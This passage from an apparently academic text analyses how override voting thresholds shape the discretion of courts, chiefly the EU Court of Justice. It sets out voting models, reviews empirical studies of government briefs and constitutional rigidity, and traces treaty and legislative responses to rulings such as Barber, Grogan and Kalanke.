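Decisions can also be linked in a way that makes unanimity less likely. Suppose each ruling under a 20-member treaty benefits exactly one member, each member is equally likely to be the one that benefits, and only that member opposes reversal. Every member would accept 95% of reversals, but the 20 would never all accept the same one. Bargaining can have a similar effect, since a veto is worth most when everyone else has already agreed, and the last government can demand concessions. The 25% and 0.02% figures show how quickly universal consent becomes harder to get as a group grows, but they are poor forecasts for any particular ruling.

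### Ratification and other approvals

Many overrides need the approval of more than one body. Suppose a council of seven governments needs five votes to override a ruling. On its own, this rule gives adjudicators a zone of discretion from 3 to 5. A parliament whose members all want a reading of 6 must also approve any override. A ruling at 6 is then safe, because the parliament will reject any narrower replacement. If the parliament wanted 4 instead, the zone would stay at 3 to 5. An extra veto can widen the zone but cannot shrink it.

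National ratification can have the same effect. A government willing to narrow a ruling may have a parliament that likes the ruling, or voters who reject the amendment for unrelated reasons, so the zone can be wider than the governments' own positions suggest.

Tsebelis and Garrett used this reasoning to trace how the EU court's discretion changed over time. Under the Luxembourg compromise, governments kept national vetoes for about 20 years after 1966, when majority voting was supposed to begin. During that period the Court had wide discretion in interpreting legislation, though there was little of it to interpret. The Single European Act brought majority voting into regular use and narrowed that discretion. The European Parliament later became an equal partner in much of the legislative process, which probably widened the Court's discretion again because Parliament and the governments usually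 wanted different things. None of these changes affected the Court's discretion in rulings based on the treaties, since treaty revision required unanimity throughout.

Tsebelis and Garrett did not expect the Court to use all the discretion it has in the model. It seemed reluctant to act in fields that governments see as central to their sovereignty, for fear that governments would cut back its powers.

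### More than one issue

When a ruling affects two issues at once, such as how far a treaty opens national markets and how strictly it lets governments regulate business, the possible readings lie on a plane instead of a line. Tsebelis illustrates this with three veto players whose preferred policies form a triangle. They cannot overturn a ruling inside the triangle, because any change would move the policy further from what at least one of them wants. A court that prefers a policy outside the triangle does best by choosing the point on the triangle's edge closest to that policy.

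He then adds a fourth veto player, whose consent is needed only to amend the constitution. If that player's position is outside the triangle, the safe area grows for rulings based on the constitution but not for those based on ordinary law. A court whose preferred policy lies in the extra area can protect that policy by basing its ruling on the constitution. The EU's court has a similar choice between treaty articles and directives.

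When rulings cover two issues and are points on a plane, a simple majority threshold usually leaves no ruling safe, unlike the one at 4, because some majority can nearly always find a change it prefers. Higher thresholds short of unanimity may also leave no ruling safe if there are enough separate issues. Under unanimity, however, a ruling that lies among the members' positions is safe regardless of the number of issues.

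### Who can propose an override

A commission with the sole right to propose overrides can protect a ruling it likes by proposing nothing. It may also propose nothing when it wants a change, if members can amend its proposal. Cooter and Gilbert use committees in the US Congress to distinguish a closed rule, under which legislators can only accept or reject a bill, from an open rule, under which they can rewrite it. Suppose an override takes five votes, the adjudicator has ruled at 6 and the commission wants a reading of 5.5. Under a closed rule, the commission will propose 5.5, and the five members at 1 to 5 will accept. Under an open rule, those members might amend the proposal to just above 4, which the commission likes less than the original ruling, so it may propose nothing and leave the ruling at 6. The EU's limits on amending Commission proposals bring the EU closer to a closed rule.

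### Side payments

The basic model leaves out the buyouts that Scharpf considered. We can add them by measuring each member's loss as the distance between the ruling and that member's preferred reading. Under unanimity, replacing a ruling at 7 with one at 4 would leave members 1 to 5 better off by a total of 13, while members 6 and 7 would lose 1 and 3, so a total payment of slightly more than 4 should be enough to win their consent.

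The two losers may not settle for so little, because each has a veto and can hold out for a large share of the deal's surplus of 9. Members can trade concessions on other subjects more easily when a conference is revising a whole treaty than when they are voting on one clause. Cooter and Gilbert make the same distinction between constitutional conventions and single constitutional amendments. A convention can make changes that no single-issue vote would produce, but each added subject makes agreement harder.

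### Misjudging the reaction

If judges knew exactly what legislators would accept and wanted to avoid reversals, legislators would never need to override them. When an override happens, at least one of those conditions has failed. In 1976 the US Supreme Court held that a federal law against sex discrimination at work did not cover discrimination based on pregnancy, and Congress changed the law two years later. Governments added the Barber protocol to the Maastricht Treaty to counter a ruling by the EU court. Tsebelis and Garrett treat the protocol as good evidence that the EU court does not always predict governments' reactions correctly.

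Uncertainty can make a judge more cautious, because a ruling near the edge of the zone might turn out to be outside it. It can also protect bold rulings, if governments cannot tell which partners would support an override and so do not think it worth starting the process. For a ruling to last, judges would have to anticipate the views of future governments. A unanimity rule makes this easier, since one sympathetic government at any given time is enough to block a reversal.

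### Whether rulings should be hard to reverse

The usual argument for a high threshold is that it makes promises believable. Cooter and Gilbert give the example of a company deciding whether to build factories in a country whose government promises not to seize them. If the government can withdraw the promise by an ordinary vote, the company may not invest. Similarly, a state that opens its market in return for access to its partners' markets wants to know that a majority will not redefine the bargain later.

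High thresholds have limits. If a government would lose as much by ignoring a rule as by lawfully changing it, making amendment harder will not make its promise any more believable. Members may also refuse to sign a promise they can never revisit. The US Constitution stopped Congress from banning the slave trade for 20 years, which helped persuade slave states to join. Cooter and Gilbert argue that the free states would not have signed if the protection had been permanent.

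These examples concern promises that the parties actually made, whereas members do not consent to each ruling. Supporters of strong courts can reply that members also promised to accept an independent adjudicator's decisions, and that a promise means little if the government that made it can decide what it requires.

Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *How the European Legal System Works*, describe the EU's court as a trustee. A trustee has authority of its own, whereas an agent is supposed to do what its principals want, and they can correct it when it doesn't. The EU court's authority includes the power to decide how far that authority extends. Stone Sweet and Brunell also argue that the threat of override is not credible. On the trustee view, this independence is part of what the members set up and need not be a defect.

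Tsebelis and Garrett start from the agent view, in which governments delegate to courts because they cannot write rules for every situation, and accept the risk that judges will pursue their own aims. But Tsebelis and Garrett also think governments generally understand the institutions they create. They reject Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli's argument that the Court can hide its political aims behind legal reasoning, since governments have more reason than academics to watch what it does. If governments understand the Court, their decision to keep unanimity for treaty revision looks like acceptance of its independence. Scharpf's theory offers another explanation, that some governments want a lower threshold but cannot get the others to agree.

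A second defence of high thresholds is that they protect minorities with a lot at stake. Suppose the member at 1 cares three times as much as each of the others about how far the ruling is from its preferred reading. The reading with the smallest total loss is then 3 instead of 4. A simple majority would move a ruling at 3 to 4, but a five-vote threshold would keep it at 3. If the member at 7 cares three times as much instead, the reading with the smallest total loss is 5, yet the same threshold still protects a ruling at 3. A high threshold helps the members who like the existing ruling, whether or not they have the most to lose.

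Any change in the law also burdens people, who have to learn and adapt to new rules. In one of Cooter and Gilbert's examples, four voters would each gain 1 from a change and three would each lose 1, while adapting would reduce every voter's payoff by 0.25. The majority would vote for the change and gain a net total of 3, but the minority would lose 3.75. A higher threshold would prevent that, but it would not prevent an adjudicator from imposing similar burdens with a new ruling, because the members do not vote on the ruling before it takes effect.

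These benefits must be weighed against the harm of keeping a reading that most members dislike. If all seven members care equally, their total loss is 12 when the reading is 4. An adjudicator that always chooses the broadest safe ruling raises that loss to 13 when an override takes five votes, 16 when it takes six and 21 when it takes all seven. More than half of the extra loss under unanimity comes from requiring the seventh vote. With a six-vote threshold, any two members could still block an override, but one member could not do so alone.

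## Statistical tests of whether the threat of override restrains courts

In the voting model, judges who know what members will accept stay within the zone of discretion, so the threat of override can restrain them even if members never carry it out. Real judges may not behave this way. The ideal test would compare a court's ruling with the one it would have given without the threat, which nobody can observe. Most researchers have therefore asked the narrower question of whether the EU's Court of Justice rules differently when governments tell it in advance what they want.

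### Governments' observations as a measure of threat

The evidence comes from the preliminary reference procedure. After a national judge sends a question to the EU Court of Justice, member governments and the Commission have two months to file written briefs arguing for a particular answer. An Advocate General, an independent legal adviser, usually then gives an opinion that the Court need not follow. Because the judges rule last, researchers can record what each government wanted beforehand.

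Most governments file no brief in most cases. König and Eschenwecker (2025), in *The European Court of Justice and legal European integration*, report that the most common number of government briefs is one, typically from the state whose own court referred the question. The Commission files in nearly every case. Silence is hard to interpret because a government may not care about the question, may expect another government to make the same argument, or may think the Court won't listen.

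A brief is also a legal argument, so the Court may side with the governments that file one because it finds them convincing. Researchers usually address this by comparing cases in which the Advocate General gave the same advice, treating that advice as a neutral measure of the legal merits. If government opposition is still associated with more cautious rulings, persuasion becomes a less likely explanation, though still a possible one, because judges can be convinced by an argument that the Advocate General rejected.

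### A disputed correlation

In *Judicial behavior under political constraints*, Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008) used briefs to study the European Court of Justice's rulings from 1987 to 1997. They considered the threat that governments acting together might override a ruling and the threat that a single government might refuse to comply with it. They found that governments' preferences systematically and substantially affected the Court's decisions.

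It is not obvious why one or two briefs should worry a court. For most of those years the Community had 12 members with 76 votes in the Council, and a qualified majority required 54. France, like the other largest states, had ten votes, so a hostile brief from France represented ten of the 54 votes needed to change a directive and one of the 12 governments needed to change the treaty. If the judges yielded to that brief because they feared an override, they must have taken it as a sign of what the governments that had not filed briefs thought.

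The judges may have feared non-compliance rather than override. A government can ignore a ruling more easily when other governments have publicly taken its side, so briefs supporting it raise both threats. The difference matters for the joint-decision trap because a high override threshold does not stop a government from disobeying.

Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, analysed the same data and concluded that the threat of override was not credible. They also thought that non-compliance strengthened the Court, because a government that disobeys gives companies and individuals a reason to sue. National judges then refer new questions from these cases to the Court, which gives it more opportunities to repeat and extend its reading of the law.

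This dispute reflected an older argument about who drives European integration. Intergovernmentalists think national governments control its pace, including the pace of the Court. Neofunctionalists think litigants, national judges and EU institutions build demand for common rules that governments struggle to resist. Carrubba and his colleagues had argued that the data supported intergovernmentalism. Stone Sweet and Brunell wrote that in a direct comparison neofunctionalism "wins in a landslide".

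The small number of briefs helps their case, since an override needs far more governments than usually file briefs. But it also weakens any conclusion drawn from them, including theirs. If briefs are a poor measure of what governments want, a test based on them may miss a real threat. Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla made a related point in a reply in the same issue of the journal. A court that judges the risk of override accurately will avoid rulings that would provoke one, so the rarity of overrides does not show that the threat is empty.

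### Observational equivalence

Researchers call this problem observational equivalence. Two explanations predict the same observations, so they cannot be told apart by observation. For example, suppose the seven members in the voting model, whose preferred readings run from 1 to 7, need five votes to override a ruling. The broadest safe ruling is then 5.

A cautious court would like to rule at 7 but settles for 5 to avoid an override. A sincere court rules at 5 because it thinks that is what the treaty means. An unconcerned court rules at 7 because it knows the member governments are too busy to override anything. Members never override any of the three, so a researcher who only counts overrides cannot tell the courts apart.

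The courts do differ in how they respond to a new threshold:

| Court | Ruling when an override takes 5 of 7 votes | Ruling when it takes all 7 | Overrides observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 7 | None |
| Sincere | 5 | 5 | None |
| Unconcerned | 7 | 7 | None |

Only a cautious court changes its ruling in response to the threat of override. A good test of that threat therefore needs variation in the override threshold, or at least in how close governments are to reaching it. Briefs provide some variation in how close governments are, but governments choose when to file them. A government may not bother to file a brief if it expects the Court to be cautious anyway or to ignore the brief.

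### Larsson and Naurin's test

Larsson and Naurin (2016), in *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty*, assume that the Court cannot be sure how governments will react to a ruling. Cautious judges therefore look for signals about the risk of an override, and sometimes misread them. On this view, even a court that takes the threat seriously will occasionally be overridden.

The study used preliminary references from between 1997 and 2008. It weighted each government's brief by the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a state's votes in the Council turn a losing coalition into a winning one. A brief from Germany therefore counted for more than one from Luxembourg. The study also controlled for the positions of the Commission and the Advocate General.

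The Court's rulings correlated strongly with the political signals it received, and legal merit did not fully explain the correlation. Larsson and Naurin concluded that earlier research had underestimated the importance of override. But they called override a "fairly blunt mechanism" for balancing a court's independence against its accountability, and did not think it gave governments precise control.

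They also argued that the Court's supporters carry more weight than its opponents. The voting rules may explain why. From 1995 to 2004, the Council had 87 votes. Opponents of a ruling needed 62 to pass a new directive, while defenders needed 26 to block one. A large state with ten votes therefore supplied 16% of the votes opponents needed, but 38% of the votes defenders needed.

The most direct test of the override threat compares questions that governments could settle by a qualified majority with questions on which they would need unanimity. The threshold should not affect how well good legal arguments persuade judges or how likely a government is to disobey, but it should affect judges who fear an override. Suppose the same governments object with the same force to two rulings, one interpreting a directive that a qualified majority could amend and the other a treaty article that could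 be amended only unanimously. Judges worried about an override should give way more often on the directive. If they give way equally often on both, something other than the override threat is influencing them.

Larsson and Naurin say that the pattern in their results fits the override mechanism. An overall correlation between briefs and rulings gives that claim only limited support, since persuasion and fear of disobedience would produce one too. Stronger support depends on the contrast between override thresholds, which is difficult to measure with a single score for government opposition. Suppose five large states file briefs against an expansive reading and one small state files in favour. Subtracting the friendly votes from the hostile ones gives a strongly hostile score. That score reflects a real danger of override if the ruling interprets a directive, but the danger is close to zero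 if it interprets a treaty article, because overriding it then requires unanimity. Council voting weights are irrelevant in that case, and the one friendly government can protect the ruling by itself.

### How the Court handles opposition

Later studies have looked at ways the Court might react to governments other than by ruling differently. König and Eschenwecker summarise several, including Cheruvu and Krehbiel (2022), which found that briefs against further integration make the Court more likely to assign a case to a larger chamber of judges. Small chambers tend to follow the Advocate General and to favour EU rules over national ones, and they are more likely to have a majority whose views differ from those of the Court as a whole. Moving a contested case to a larger chamber therefore makes an extreme ruling less likely.

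Schroeder (2024) studied how often the Court hands part of a question back to the national judge who asked it. This would be an easy way to avoid a confrontation, because the Court can state a general principle and leave the judge to apply it to the national law in dispute. Yet the Court was less likely to do so when more governments took part. This does not fit a simple account of a timid court, although governments may also file more briefs on questions that clearly need one answer for the whole EU.

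Lindholm and colleagues (2025) found, as Larsson and colleagues had earlier, that the Court gives more elaborate legal reasons when it departs from what governments asked for. Other work by Cheruvu found that judges respond more to briefs from the governments that appointed them, especially when the judge is the rapporteur, who prepares the case for the rest of the panel.

These findings are stronger evidence that the judges notice opposition than that they retreat from it. A longer and more careful judgment may help the Court impose a reading that governments dislike, by making it harder to attack later. The influence of the appointing government has little to do with override thresholds, because a judge who wants another term has reason to please that government however many votes it would take to reverse the ruling.

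### The Commission and the Advocate General

König and Eschenwecker's study is the main challenge to the view that governments' signals restrain the Court. They used the IUROPA database, which records the positions of governments, the Commission, the Advocate General and the Court on 5,333 legal questions from 1995 to 2011. Coders judged whether each position would preserve national sovereignty, restrict it or have a mixed effect. They agreed completely on 75% of the questions and chose opposite sides on only 3%. König and Eschenwecker dropped questions unrelated to sovereignty and those with unclear or missing rulings, which left 3,931.

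Earlier models estimated only which way each signal pushed the Court. König and Eschenwecker added the number of actors that took a clear position, because they expected clear advice to make the Court more willing to take a side. On this measure, one clear position from the Commission or the Advocate General had about the same effect as clear positions from eight governments. The new model also predicted the Court's rulings much better than the earlier ones, and removing the governments' briefs barely changed its accuracy.

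The table gives the model's predicted chance that the Court will preserve national sovereignty. For the two outer columns, König and Eschenwecker moved the governments' combined position by two standard deviations, roughly the weight of two large and two medium-sized states.

| Advice from the Commission and Advocate General | Questions | Governments shifted towards sovereignty | Governments as observed | Governments shifted towards integration |
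|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour sovereignty | 581 | 78% | 80% | 70% |
| Only one takes a clear side, for sovereignty | 465 | 57% | 47% | 38% |
| Neither takes a clear side | 1,079 | 32% | 11% | 8% |
| They take opposite sides | 372 | 44% | 35% | 34% |
| Only one takes a clear side, for integration | 555 | 22% | 10% | 12% |
| Both favour integration | 879 | 13% | 6% | 9% |

In the middle column, the chance of a ruling for sovereignty falls from 80% to 6% as the advice from the Commission and the Advocate General changes. The governments' positions, which vary across each row, make far less difference. When the two advisers agree, the most likely ruling is the one they recommend, even if governments are strongly against it.

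König and Eschenwecker call the governments' influence "marginal", which may still understate it. When the rows are weighted by the number of questions, the shift towards sovereignty raises the average chance of a sovereignty-preserving ruling from about 26% to 37%. The effect is largest when neither adviser takes a clear side. The chance then nearly triples, rising by 21 percentage points. König and Eschenwecker play this down partly because a mixed ruling remains the most likely outcome on about nine-tenths of those questions, but an increase that large would matter to a government that cares about the policy at stake. The better reason to call the influence small is that governments seldom use it, since at most one government took a clear position on 60% of the questions.

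These results also do not clearly show that the Court's friends have more influence than its foes. When neither adviser takes a clear side, a shift towards sovereignty raises the chance of a ruling for sovereignty by 21 percentage points, and an equal shift towards integration raises the chance of a ruling for integration by 19. König and Eschenwecker emphasise a larger difference in how often each shift changes the most likely outcome. The shift towards sovereignty does so on roughly 10% of the questions, and the shift towards integration on hardly any. Neither comparison shows the advantage that Larsson and Naurin found for the Court's friends.

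König and Eschenwecker found that advice from the Commission had much the same effect on the Court as advice from the Advocate General, and that when the two disagreed, the Court most often followed the Advocate General. If judges followed the Commission because it can usually prevent an override by declining to propose one, the Commission should matter much more than the Advocate General, who has no power over legislation. The results fit better with König and Eschenwecker's own explanation, that judges want reliable information about how a legal interpretation will work in later cases.

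The estimates cover only governments' direct influence on the Court, but governments may also influence it through the people who advise it. The Commission often knows roughly what governments will tolerate and may adjust its position before it files. The Advocate General reads every brief before giving an opinion. Suppose the Commission privately favours a broad reading but recommends a narrow one because it expects most governments to revolt, and the Court adopts the narrow reading. The model would attribute that result to the Commission, although the governments' likely reaction produced it. The estimates also leave out any influence governments have through the size of the chamber, which König and Eschenwecker hold constant. They say explicitly that they measure direct effects and do not claim to have shown causation in a strict sense, but a test of whether the threat of override restrains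 the Court needs the total effect.

König and Eschenwecker's conclusions about the reach of rulings need more caution than their conclusions about which side the rulings favour. They want to explain when the Court lays down broad doctrine that binds national judges in future cases, but their data record which side a ruling favoured on a particular question. They treat a clear win for either side as broad and a mixed result as narrow, even though a court can give one side a clear win on facts so unusual that the ruling hardly affects anyone else.

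The Court followed joint advice to protect sovereignty about as faithfully as joint advice to restrict it, which also complicates the common assumption that it always wants more integration. It did favor integration when only one adviser took a clear side. The model predicts that the Court will nearly always accept a lone recommendation for more integration, but will accept one for sovereignty only about two-thirds of the time.

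The data end in 2011 because the Report for the Hearing, which summarised governments' briefs for the judges, is no longer available. They begin more than 30 years after the rulings on direct effect and primacy, so they cannot show whether governments' views restrained the Court when it established these foundations of EU law. By 2010 the Advocate General was giving an opinion in only about 60% of cases, down from nearly all in the 1990s. If clear advice has become scarcer since then, governments' briefs may now influence the Court more.

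### A comparison across countries

The EU studies cover only one court and a handful of voting rules, so comparing countries gives much more variation in the override threshold. In *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence*, Tsebelis asks whether courts strike down more laws in countries where the constitution is harder to amend.

Where the constitution is easy to amend, Tsebelis expects few judges to strike down laws the government supports, because they risk being overruled. Where it is hard to amend, judges can strike down laws safely, but those who agree with the government will not want to. He therefore predicts that courts under rigid constitutions will strike down laws at a higher rate on average, and that this rate will vary more. He measures the variation because researchers rarely know what judges want.

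Tsebelis's data cover constitutional judgments from 2003 in 30 democracies. He counted only judgments on measures adopted by the government still in office, because a court that strikes down a previous government's law may be helping the current one. A US Supreme Court decision striking down Barack Obama's health-care law would therefore have counted as a sign of independence while Obama was president, but not under Donald Trump. For each country, he divided the number of measures struck down by the total number upheld or struck down. He compared this rate with an index of constitutional rigidity, which ranges in the sample from 0.5 for Israel to about 1.49 for the United States.

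The average strike rate rose with rigidity, as Tsebelis predicted. A one-point increase on the index, about the difference between Israel and the United States, went with a strike rate 46 percentage points higher. The p-value was 0.038, meaning that if rigidity made no difference, chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about 4% of the time. Having a specialised constitutional court, as Germany and Italy do, had no clear effect. Variation also increased with rigidity, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.268), a result Tsebelis attributes to the small number of countries.

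The small number of judgments from some countries is a more serious problem than the number of countries. Ten of the 30 countries have fewer than ten judgments. The United States has three, and Canada and Israel have one each, yet each country counts as much as Belgium, which has 422. Canada has a strike rate of 100% because its court struck down the only measure in its sample. Some of these ten countries affect the result considerably, including Israel and India, which have flexible constitutions and struck down no measures, and Canada and Niger, which have rigid constitutions and struck down every measure in their samples.

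The relationship is much less certain without those ten countries. A simpler version of the model, which leaves out the prediction about variation, gives an estimate of 43 percentage points for all 30 countries, with a standard error of 22. The same model gives about 28 points for the other 20, with a standard error of about 34, so those data are quite compatible with no relationship.

Individual countries do not always fit either. Hungary's constitution was much easier to amend than Bolivia's, yet both countries' courts struck down 36% of the measures they judged. Courts in Spain, Lithuania and Albania struck down more than 70%, although all three countries are towards the flexible end of the index. Lithuania's courts struck down 49 of 61 measures, so a tiny sample does not explain their high rate. Tsebelis separately tested whether rigidity is a necessary condition for courts to strike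 down measures, and found strong support (p = 0.002). These three countries show that "necessary" cannot mean that judges under a flexible constitution never confront the government.

The strike rate also has an observational equivalence problem. A government that knows what its constitutional court will accept can write its laws accordingly, leaving the court nothing to strike down. Tsebelis accepts this, and argues that strikes happen mainly when governments misjudge what the court will accept. He also argues that we can't infer anything about a court's independence from a judgment upholding a law, because the judges may have agreed with the law, feared the government, or already influenced how the government drafted it. The strike rate therefore depends partly on how well governments predict their courts, and this may differ between countries for reasons unrelated to amendment rules.

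Comparisons within one country avoid some of these difficulties. Tsebelis cites Santoni and Zucchini's study of Italy from 1956 to 1992, which found more disputes over the constitutionality of laws when more parties had to agree to amend the constitution. Studies of Mexico found that its Supreme Court was more willing to strike down laws when power was more divided, as it was after the long-ruling PRI lost the presidency in 2000. Brown (2022) found that US state supreme courts struck down fewer laws where constitutional amendments were more frequent, and more where the judges' views were further from the legislature's. Brown's result is especially useful because it accounts for the judges' views, which the comparison between countries had to leave out.

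Together with the cross-national data, these studies make it reasonable to think that national judges pay some attention to how easily politicians could reverse them. That finding does not automatically apply to the EU. A national government with a secure majority can often start the process of amending the constitution on its own, and its judges know whom they would be provoking, whereas the EU's court faces 27 governments that rarely tell it what they think.

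### Changes in the threshold over time

Changes in the EU's voting rules allow a better test. Each major treaty revision since the 1980s has moved some policy fields from unanimity to qualified-majority voting. A researcher could compare the Court's rulings on legislation in one of those fields before and after the change, using its rulings on treaty articles in the same field as a control. If the Court fears override, it should become more responsive to governments on legislation after the threshold falls, and its treaty rulings should change less.

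The Single European Act would have offered the best test, but it took effect in July 1987, and the briefs that Carrubba and his colleagues studied begin that year. The IUROPA data do span the treaties of Amsterdam, Nice and Lisbon, all of which extended majority voting. Conferences to revise the treaties offer another comparison, because governments can then strike package deals, which make even unanimity easier to reach. König and Eschenwecker found that the Court's readiness to take a clear side varied considerably from year to year. They thought this suggested that political context mattered, in line with earlier work by Castro-Montero and colleagues on periods of treaty negotiation.

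Even a convincing result would show only how judges behaved before a ruling, not how long the ruling lasted or whether governments that opposed it tried to change it. A timid court could still issue rulings that no later majority can undo, because it stayed within what the governments then in office would accept. To find out what happens after governments lose, researchers have to follow individual rulings for years, as Larsson (2021) did with 27 that governments had opposed.

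## What EU governments did about rulings they opposed

EU governments have amended the treaties in response to at least three rulings of the Court of Justice. Larsson (2021), in *Political and constitutional overrides*, lists *Barber*, on pensions, *Grogan*, on abortion, and *Kalanke*, on preferences for women in hiring. Each amendment needed the consent of every member state, so unanimity can be reached. But the governments sought only small changes, which left most of what the judges had decided in place.

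### Three treaty changes

Douglas Barber lost his job at a British insurance company at 52. Under the company's pension scheme, women who lost their jobs could draw a pension from age 50, but men had to wait until 55. The 1957 Treaty of Rome required equal pay for men and women, and in *Barber v. Guardian Royal Exchange Assurance Group* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that pensions from such schemes counted as pay. XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* called the ruling probably the most momentous the Court had given for British employers, many of whom had built their schemes around different pension ages.

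The judges said the ruling would not apply to the past, but it was unclear what they meant. A man who retired in 2000 after 30 years with one employer might be entitled to equal treatment for his whole pension, because he retired after the ruling, or only for the ten years he had worked since. Governments chose the second, cheaper reading in a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty, which they signed in 1992. Under *Protocol (No 33) concerning Article 157* (2020), as it is now called, benefits earned before 17 May 1990 do not count as pay, except for people who had already started a claim.

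In October 1993, a few weeks before the protocol took effect, the Court adopted the same limit in a case about a Dutch window cleaners' pension fund, *Ten Oever v Stichting Bedrijfspensioenfonds voor het Glazenwassers- en Schoonmaakbedrijf*. The judges may have given way to the governments, or they may have intended the limit from the start.

The European Court of Justice gave way on little else. In *Vroege v NCIV Instituut voor Volkshuisvesting B V*, in 1994, it held that the time limit did not cover the right to join a pension scheme. Another of its judgments (European Court of Justice, 1994) confirmed that workers and their surviving relatives could enforce equal treatment against a scheme's trustees. Employers were still arguing about *Barber* a generation later. Advocate General Tanchev (2019) reported that more than £100 million depended on how the British supermarket chain Safeway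 had equalised its pension ages. The protocol matters less every year, however. It exempts 20 of the 30 years worked by the man who retired in 2000, but only five of the 40 worked by a man who retired in 2025.

*Grogan* began when student groups in Ireland, where the constitution then banned abortion, published information on how to get one in Britain. In 1991 the Court held that abortion was a service under the treaty, so the rules on free movement of services could apply to it. It also held that the students could not rely on those rules because they had no business connection with the clinics. Ireland had won the case but could now expect another challenge. The other governments agreed to a protocol under which nothing in the treaties would affect the Irish ban. The protocol is still in force and is listed as Protocol 35 in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*. Irish voters repealed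 the ban in 2018, so the protocol now protects a clause that lets the Irish parliament regulate abortion as it chooses.

In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a rule in Bremen, Germany, that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men for jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, governments added an article to the Amsterdam Treaty that expressly allowed such positive measures. Before the article took effect, the Court accepted a similar German rule that made exceptions for individual men. In 2000, however, it held that even the new article did not allow Sweden to appoint a less qualified candidate under its own rule, because it considered the rule disproportionate. As Scharpf had warned, the Court that had given the unwelcome ruling also interpreted the amendment.

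All three changes came out of conferences that were revising the treaties as a whole, so nobody had to start a treaty revision over a single ruling. The changes also had few drawbacks for the other governments. Stone Sweet and Brunell argue that when governments did try to nullify controversial rulings, they failed to constrain the Court, which continued along the same lines. The later pension cases support this argument, though *Ten Oever* shows that governments could get the specific limit they wanted.

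### The 27 most contested rulings

Larsson wanted to know how often governments respond to rulings they dislike, which three famous examples cannot show. He went back to the data on rulings from 1997 to 2008 that he and Naurin had used to study the threat of override. He looked for cases in which the Court had favoured deeper integration although governments with about 30% of the Council's votes had argued against it. Germany, France and the United Kingdom together had roughly that share. Such opposition is unusual, and only 27 rulings qualified. Larsson then traced what EU legislators had done about each one.

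He counted seven overrides and classified each by what would happen to a later claimant in the same position as the one who had won. If the new law allows the later claimant to lose, the override is a nullification. If the law changes only part of the result, the override is a modification. An insulation leaves the result unchanged but stops judges from applying the same reasoning in a neighbouring field.

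| Ruling | What the Court decided | What legislators did | Larsson's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grzelczyk* (2001) | Belgium could not deny a student from another member state support that it gave its own students | A 2004 directive exempted support for students without a permanent right of residence | Nullification |
| *Bidar* (2005) | The ban on discrimination covered British support for students from other member states | The same 2004 directive | Nullification |
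| *Watts* (2006) | The British health service might have to pay the full cost of hospital care abroad, whatever the effect on its budget | A 2011 directive capped payment at the cost of treatment at home and gave more weight to budget planning | Nullification |
| *Laval* (2007) | A Swedish union could not use industrial action to make a Latvian company pay more than minimum rates | A 2018 directive replaced "minimum rates of pay" with the broader term "remuneration" | Modification |
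| *Kreil* (2000) | Germany's exclusion of women from most military jobs broke EU rules on sex discrimination | A 2000 directive exempted the armed forces from new rules on age discrimination | Insulation |
| *SECAP* (2008) | Italy could not automatically reject unusually low bids for public works | A 2014 directive let public authorities give less weight to price | Insulation |
| *Ninni-Orasche* (2003) | Even a very short job could give someone the rights of an EU "worker" | A 2004 directive set conditions that the claimant would have failed | "Disintegration" |

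Larsson needed the last category because the governments did more than undo the ruling. Before *Ninni-Orasche*, national authorities could decide case by case whether to accept people with very short jobs as workers. Larsson argues that under the directive, someone in the claimant's position could not qualify at all, so the law ended up less favourable to her than if she had never sued.

Seven overrides in 27 rulings is a generous count. Legislators adopted the 2004 directive almost a year before the Court decided *Bidar*, so they cannot have been responding to that ruling. In *Kreil* and *SECAP*, the claimants would still win today. Excluding these three cases leaves four overrides, or about 15% of the 27 rulings instead of 26%. Larsson also admits that *Watts* is hard to classify and might count as a modification, because the new rules let authorities refuse payment only on certain grounds.

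Larsson's method could also miss overrides. He chose the 30% cut-off partly to keep the number of cases manageable, and he might have found more overrides with a lower one. The rulings are also not a representative sample of the Court's work, since he picked those most likely to provoke a response.

Seven cases led to legislative responses other than overrides, though two of them, *Grzelczyk* and *Kreil*, also count as overrides. Legislators cut back part of *Grzelczyk* and wrote the rest into law, confirming that a student who applies for social assistance does not automatically lose the right of residence. Roughly half of the 27 rulings led to no legislative response.

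The successful overrides took from a few months to more than a decade. The directive that reversed *Ninni-Orasche* came within six months, while Swedish unions waited more than ten years for the partial correction of *Laval*. In *Jaeger* (2003), the Court held that a doctor's on-call hours at a hospital count as working time, even if the doctor is asleep. Most governments wanted to override the ruling, but the European Parliament held a second veto and blocked them. The voting model predicts this result when a parliament and a council want different things.

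### Political and constitutional overrides

Larsson calls all seven of his cases political overrides, meaning that a law or treaty change materially altered the policy effect of a ruling. In a constitutional override, governments contest the court's mandate and cut it back, for instance by removing a subject from its jurisdiction. He found none among the 27 cases. *Barber* and *Kalanke* also led to political overrides in his view, but *Grogan* is harder to classify because the governments limited the reach of EU law on one subject in one country.

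The distinction matters because judges may care about different things. A judge with strong policy aims has reason to fear even a small correction. Suppose higher numbers mean broader readings of a clause, the reading before the case was 2, and 5 was the broadest reading safe from override. If the judges rule at 7 and legislators bring the reading back to 4, the judges have still gained, but they would have gained more by ruling at 5. A judge who cares mainly about the Court's authority may not mind the correction, since legislators are allowed to change laws.

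Larsson reports that the legal scholar Gareth Davies calls legislation meant to override a ruling "not true override" if it respects the Court's interpretation of the treaties. Legislators are then only correcting secondary law in light of what the judges have told them. In *The European Union Legislature as an Agent of the European Court of Justice*, Davies (2016) argues that the legislature in substance works for the Court. Most constitutions leave policy to legislators, but the EU treaties fix many of its goals and methods. The treaties are vague, and the Court decides what they require and can annul laws that depart from its view.

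Larsson's first reply is that 66% of the Court's cases involve no treaty interpretation, so legislators can respond to most rulings without amending the treaties. But this figure counts a minor customs case and a landmark ruling equally, and the rulings that worry governments most may well be in the other third. Davies goes further in *Legislative control of the European Court of Justice* (2014), arguing that most important questions of EU law depend on what the treaties mean.

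His other reply does more to weaken the idea that only a treaty amendment can correct a treaty-based ruling. The Court has often read the treaties differently once a directive covered the subject. In *Laval*, it cited a new directive as its reason for departing from earlier cases in which it had applied the treaty directly. Several overrides in Larsson's sample later came before the Court, which did not strike them down for breaching the treaties.

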